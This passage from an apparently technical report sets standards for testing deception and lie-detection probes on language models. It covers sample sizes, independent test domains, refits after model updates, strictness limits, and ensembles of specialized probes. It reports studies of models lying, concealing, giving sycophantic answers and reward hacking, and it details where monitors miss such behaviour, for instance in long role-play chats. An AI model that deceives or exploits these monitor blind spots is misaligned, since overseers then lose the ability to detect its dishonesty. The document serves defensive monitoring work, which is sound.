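By the same reasoning, a monitor has to perform better in a test than its target. To show that it catches at least 90 percent of cases, it can miss at most 4 out of 100, because with 5 misses a true sensitivity of just under 90 percent would still be plausible.

Testing several domains raises the required number of tests again, because each domain gives a weak monitor another chance to pass by luck. If a developer wants 95 percent confidence in ten domains at once, a simple correction allows a 0.5 percent chance of error in each. Ruling out a miss rate of 1 percent then takes 528 tests per domain with no misses, instead of 299 for a single domain.

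The tests also have to be independent. If 300 test requests are really 30 requests in ten wordings each, and the monitor catches either all ten wordings or none, the test counts as only 30 independent cases. The calculation covers only cases drawn from the same source as the test, so testing on 300 prompted lies provides no bound on the miss rate for spontaneous ones.

### Which domains to include

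The list of domains should include paired tests in which the concept's usual correlates would predict the wrong label. A lie detector would need at least the likelihood, compliance and character's-belief tests from the role-play study. Both members of a pair should follow the same prompt, and the fixed threshold has to separate them. For knowledge questions, pairs of identically worded denials are also a good test. In the *Liars' Bench* dataset on hazardous questions, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.92 without reading any activations, so only pairs with the same wording could show whether a probe detected anything more.

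Al Zami and colleagues built such a test from 78 lies and 112 honest replies that all consisted of the same sentence. They tested a direction fitted to the difference between questions that a model could answer and questions that nobody could answer. It separated the lies from the honest replies on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. A detector that passes on one model therefore needs to be tested again on the next.

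Testers should treat long conversations, role-play, and the two combined as separate domains. The factuality direction that inverted during a chat about chakras still worked on general facts, so testers should ask about the topic of the conversation and repeat the questions at several points in it. Von Klinski and colleagues leave characters that emerge over many turns to future work. Until someone runs that test at a fixed threshold, a developer who relies on a lie detector in long chats is using it in an untested domain.

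### Refits and model updates

If developers plan to retrain a monitor, they should check that the new version makes the same decisions as the old one. Similar overall scores don't ensure this. If a probe misses requests 1 to 10 out of 100 harmful ones, and a refit misses requests 11 to 20, both have a sensitivity of 90 percent. But they disagree on 20 requests, and a harmful request that the old probe would have caught may now get an answer. For SAE features, a high PW-MCC isn't enough either, because it compares the features' directions, not which inputs they fire on.

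Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 random seeds and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. Choosing the seed this way lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, far less than the 3.9-point gap between the linear probe and the best design. They still recommend trying several seeds, because results varied substantially between them. They report errors but not how often probes trained from different seeds gave different answers on the same text.

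A developer who tests one probe and never refits it can skip this requirement. But updating the language model changes its activations, which usually forces a refit. Post-training alone made one set of truth probes worse at detecting sycophantic lies, so developers should repeat the whole test after an update.

In their work on DolusChat, Hollinsworth and colleagues trained models further with reinforcement learning and then fitted a new probe on the new activations. Its rate of undetected deception matched, within the margin of error, that of the original probe on the original model's activations. This offers some reassurance that a refitted probe can work as well as the first, but it doesn't show whether the original probe would have worked on the new model.

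### How strict to be

The limits should depend on what happens after an alarm and after a miss. A researcher who uses a probe to find interesting transcripts needs no fixed limit, as long as they don't present the results as a count of every lie. The table lists suggested limits for two more demanding uses.

| Requirement | Screen before a second check | Last check before serious harm |
|---|---|---|
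| Sensitivity in the worst domain | At least 95% | At least 99% |
| False-positive rate in the worst domain | At most 5% | At most 0.1% |
| Target cases on which refits disagree | At most 5% | At most 1% |
| After a model update | Retest a sample from every domain | Repeat every test before release |

A screen can tolerate more false alarms because a second check removes most of them. If a screen flags 5 percent of harmless texts and the second check clears 98 percent of those, only 0.1 percent of harmless texts stay flagged. But the second check can't recover attacks that the screen misses. If each stage catches 95 percent of the attacks that reach it, the system catches about 90 percent. The first stage therefore needs high sensitivity above all, even if a more accurate model follows it. Kramár and colleagues avoid part of this problem by letting the probe decide only the clear cases. Passing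 the uncertain 8 percent of texts to a language model gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The requirements in the right-hand column are deliberately hard to meet. Showing a false-positive rate below 0.1 percent, for example, takes about 3,000 harmless texts per domain with no alarms. None of the probes described here has results that meet these requirements, and several would also fail those in the left-hand column. The probes can still be useful alongside other safeguards, but a developer shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as evidence that a model is honest.

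### Several probes instead of one

One could object that these requirements are too strict for a single feature. The monitor's final decision is what protects the user, so no single feature has to be consistent if several together give the right answer. The truthfulness spectrum includes directions that work only in one domain, which suggests that a set of specialized probes might do better than one general probe.

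Practical results support this. Kramár and colleagues found that different designs were best in different domains. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and separate language models pick up partly different signals, so combining them is more robust than using either alone. For particular risks, some developers have given up on general detectors. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), for example, describes probes for one narrow behaviour, where an agent exploits flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task.

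The objection is right about features, and the proposed standard already allows for it because every requirement applies to the alarm. A monitor may therefore use one direction, a hundred SAE features or a small neural network. Consistency of a single feature is useful evidence about why a monitor works and where it might fail, but a monitor can meet the standard without it.

However, each specialized probe can raise false alarms, so the thresholds have to rise as more probes are added. *AgentDecept* used separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. At a 2 percent false-positive rate, the probe for false claims detected 56.8 percent of its targets. A combined detector that raised an alarm when any of the three fired detected only 35.9 percent of the 39 deceptive runs, even though 37 of them involved false claims.

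A set of specialized probes covers only the domains its developers thought of. To estimate how it would do elsewhere, developers can leave out one domain at a time, build the monitor from the others, and measure its sensitivity on the one they left out. They should test a general probe the same way. If the specialized set has higher sensitivity in the left-out domains at the same false-positive rate, it is the better monitor, even if its individual features are inconsistent.
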